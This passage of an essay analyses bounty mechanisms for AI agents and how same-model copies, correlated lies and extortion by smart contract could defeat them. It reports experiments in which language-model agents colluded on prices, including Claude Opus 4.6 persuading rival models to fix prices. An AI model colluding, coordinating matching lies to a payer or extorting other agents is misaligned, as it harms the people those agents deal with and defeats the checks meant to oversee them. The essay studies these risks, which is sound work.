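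Requiring a deposit for each claim makes it more expensive to claim under several names. With a deposit of 20, three false claims put 60 at risk, but A must also put up 20. The payer could instead accept one claim from each verified person or company. Tomašev and colleagues include verifiable credentials in the infrastructure that agent markets need. Verification removes the anonymity that Gans and Holden set out to preserve, and a company with many subsidiaries might still obtain many credentials.

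### The same model on both sides

A and B may belong to different users and still run on the same model. Two copies that receive the same input tend to make the same choice, even if they never communicate. Best-response reasoning ignores this. It asks what agent *i* should do given a fixed belief about agent *j*, and maximises the sum over *s<sub>j</sub>* of

*P*(*s<sub>j</sub>*) *u<sub>i</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>j</sub>*).

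A copy might instead treat its own choice as evidence of what the other copy will do. It would then replace *P*(*s<sub>j</sub>*) with *P*(*s<sub>j</sub>* | *s<sub>i</sub>*), the probability of *s<sub>j</sub>* given its own choice of *s<sub>i</sub>*.

Return to the case in which A has already published its work and both agents attach refusals to their claims. An agent ends with 98 if it claims alone, −2 if both claim and 0 if it stays out. If each copy claims with probability *x*, each can expect

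98*x*(1 − *x*) − 2*x*² = 98*x* − 100*x*².

This is highest, at about 24 for each copy, when *x* is 49 percent. But a copy that took the other's 49 percent as fixed would expect 49 from claiming and 0 from staying out, so it would always claim. In the earlier equilibrium where both agents randomise, *x* is 98 percent and both have an expected payoff of 0. Copies that allow for their similarity therefore do better, but the owner collects only a quarter of the time.

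The copies would do even better with a shared signal. In a correlated equilibrium, another of Aumann's ideas, a mediator draws a signal and privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. If a coin toss decided which copy claimed and which stayed out, each would average 49. Copies might find such a signal without a mediator, for example by letting the one with the lower account number claim. But the payer needs them to decide by who did the work.

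Correlation can also upset the mechanism in which A and B name the owner and pay a fine of 1 if they disagree. When A did the work, B normally names A, because it expects A to name itself. But suppose A and B are copies, and B believes that A's report will match its own. Then naming itself seems to earn B 100, and naming A seems to earn it 0, so B names itself. A reasons the same way and also names itself, so their reports conflict and the bounty is lost.

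Matching lies were already an equilibrium with the fine of 10, and copies can reach such an equilibrium without communicating. If both name whichever agent appears first in the payer's message, they never pay a fine, and the owner collects only when its name comes first.

A copier can also use its own model to simulate the owner's decision. B can give the model A's choice 1,000 times and count how often it withdraws. B pays no filing fees for this, and the payer sees nothing suspicious. If the model withdraws more than 4 percent of the time, copying is profitable. A's instructions may differ from those B uses in the simulation, so the estimate won't be exact.

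Banning messages between claimants does little to stop copies from coordinating. The payer can shuffle the order of names separately for each agent, so a rule like "name the first" leads to disagreement half the time. It can also rely on evidence instead of matching reports. It could go further and refuse claims from two agents on the same model, but that would sometimes exclude the owner, and claimants might conceal which model they use.

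In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz examine the earlier decision of which agent to deploy. In one of their invented examples, two companies choose bargaining agents, and one company can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without intervention, each company gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the total rises, but the company that loses the tool gets slightly less, 3.85, while the other gets 4.62. Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that such bans can also discourage innovation or encourage people to get around them.

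### Evidence from pricing, auctions and simulated markets

In experiments, language models have coordinated against the people they trade with. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents had access to past prices but couldn't communicate with each other. They settled on prices above the competitive level, apparently in part to avoid a price war. The researchers found similar behaviour in auctions.

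In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues used language models as sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers both post prices. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other. How much they colluded also depended on the model, on oversight and on pressure from authority figures.

The testing company Andon Labs described a more open-ended case in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business against other models and persuaded them to fix prices, including $2.50 for standard items.

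The agents' behaviour may reflect their instructions. Andon Labs had told Claude to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, agents charged less when told in their instructions that undercutting a rival usually sells more. The risk to a payer remains, because the payer doesn't write the claimants' instructions, and a copier's developer may well instruct it to get as much money as possible.

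A better reason for caution is that the settings were simple. The same few sellers met repeatedly, so each could punish a rival that cut its prices, whereas claimants for a single bounty may never meet again. Sellers also share an interest in high prices, but A gains nothing by letting B collect. The experiments are therefore better evidence on whether copiers would work together, or whether A and B would make a deal after filing, than on whether owners would give in without getting anything in return.

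### A threat to claim unless paid

B may be able to profit from the bounty without winning it. Suppose B tells A, "Pay me 40, or I will copy your claim and refuse to withdraw." If B carries out the threat, A also refuses to withdraw and ends with −2 instead of 98. Carrying out the threat would cost A 100 and B only its fee of 2.

In a single dispute, B's threat to copy the claim is not credible. Once A has filed without paying, B would lose 2 by copying the claim and nothing by staying out, so it stays out. A can foresee this and refuses to pay. But A would lose 50 times as much as B if B carried out the threat, so a small doubt is enough to change A's mind. If A thinks there is a 1 percent chance that B would copy the claim, A would pay up to 1 to prevent it.

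Reputation can create that doubt. Suppose that B demands 10 from each of two owners in turn, and that both owners think B might be a program that always carries out its threats. We can work backward:

1. The second owner pays if it thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that B is such a program, because a 10 percent chance of losing 100 is as bad as paying 10.
2. If the first owner refuses to pay, an ordinary B may spend 2 on carrying out the threat, hoping to frighten the second owner into paying 10.
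3. In equilibrium, it does this just often enough to leave the second owner's belief at 10 percent. If both owners start with a 1 percent belief, the first owner faces a 10 percent chance of losing the bounty.

So a suspicion of 1 percent is enough to make the first owner pay, or 0.1 percent with three owners. Without any such suspicion, the threat would fail against the last owner, and therefore against every earlier one.

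B can also commit itself by publishing its code. A smart contract could hold B's fee and file a copied claim automatically unless A had paid. A could respond with a program that always files and never pays. With a demand of 40, the results are as follows, with A's first:

| | B commits to the threat | B makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays if threatened** | 58, 40 | 98, 0 |
| **A commits never to pay** | −2, −2 | 98, 0 |

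Whoever commits first, in a way that the other can see, gets its way. If both commit at once, they destroy the bounty.

Programs that can read each other's code can reach many more agreements. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz showed how two programs could cooperate in a one-off game by checking whether their code was identical. If the copiers B and C each used a program that paid the low fee to an identical program and the high fee to any other, each would get 48, and neither could gain by changing its program.

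DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study commitments of this kind for agents that can also choose when to reveal private information. They prove that such agents can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium if each expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. In the bounty example, B can hold A to 0 by threatening to copy its claim, and A can hold B to 0 by refusing to withdraw. If the two can pay each other, any division of the 98 can then be an equilibrium, including one that gives B all of it. The payer's mechanism no longer determines who benefits from the work. If the work cost A 60, it would not be worth doing if B demanded more than 38.

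DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that current systems lacked the extreme transparency and commitment their theory assumes. B's threat needs much less, because A only has to understand one short contract. The more elaborate agreements are also fragile, since a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself would punish a program that differed in harmless ways.

A deposit makes a reputation for carrying out threats more expensive to build. If each claimant loses 20 when two claims arrive, carrying out a threat costs B 22, more than the 10 it hopes to get from the next owner. B would need to collect that amount from at least three more owners to come out ahead. But the deposit also raises A's potential loss from 100 to 120, which makes a published commitment a stronger threat.

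Verified identity would let A report B or take it to court. It would also let B build a lasting reputation as an extorter to be feared, whereas an anonymous extorter has to prove itself again with each new address. Paying an anonymous extorter is also risky for A, because the same copier can return under another name with a new demand.

An owner can protect itself by using an agent that doesn't read messages from rivals before it files. B has no reason to threaten the agent if B knows it won't read the threat. But the agent would also miss honest messages, such as one from someone who had independently finished the same work and was offering to share the bounty. Where the evidence is hard to guess, the commit-reveal protocol is a better defence, because it gives B nothing to threaten A with.
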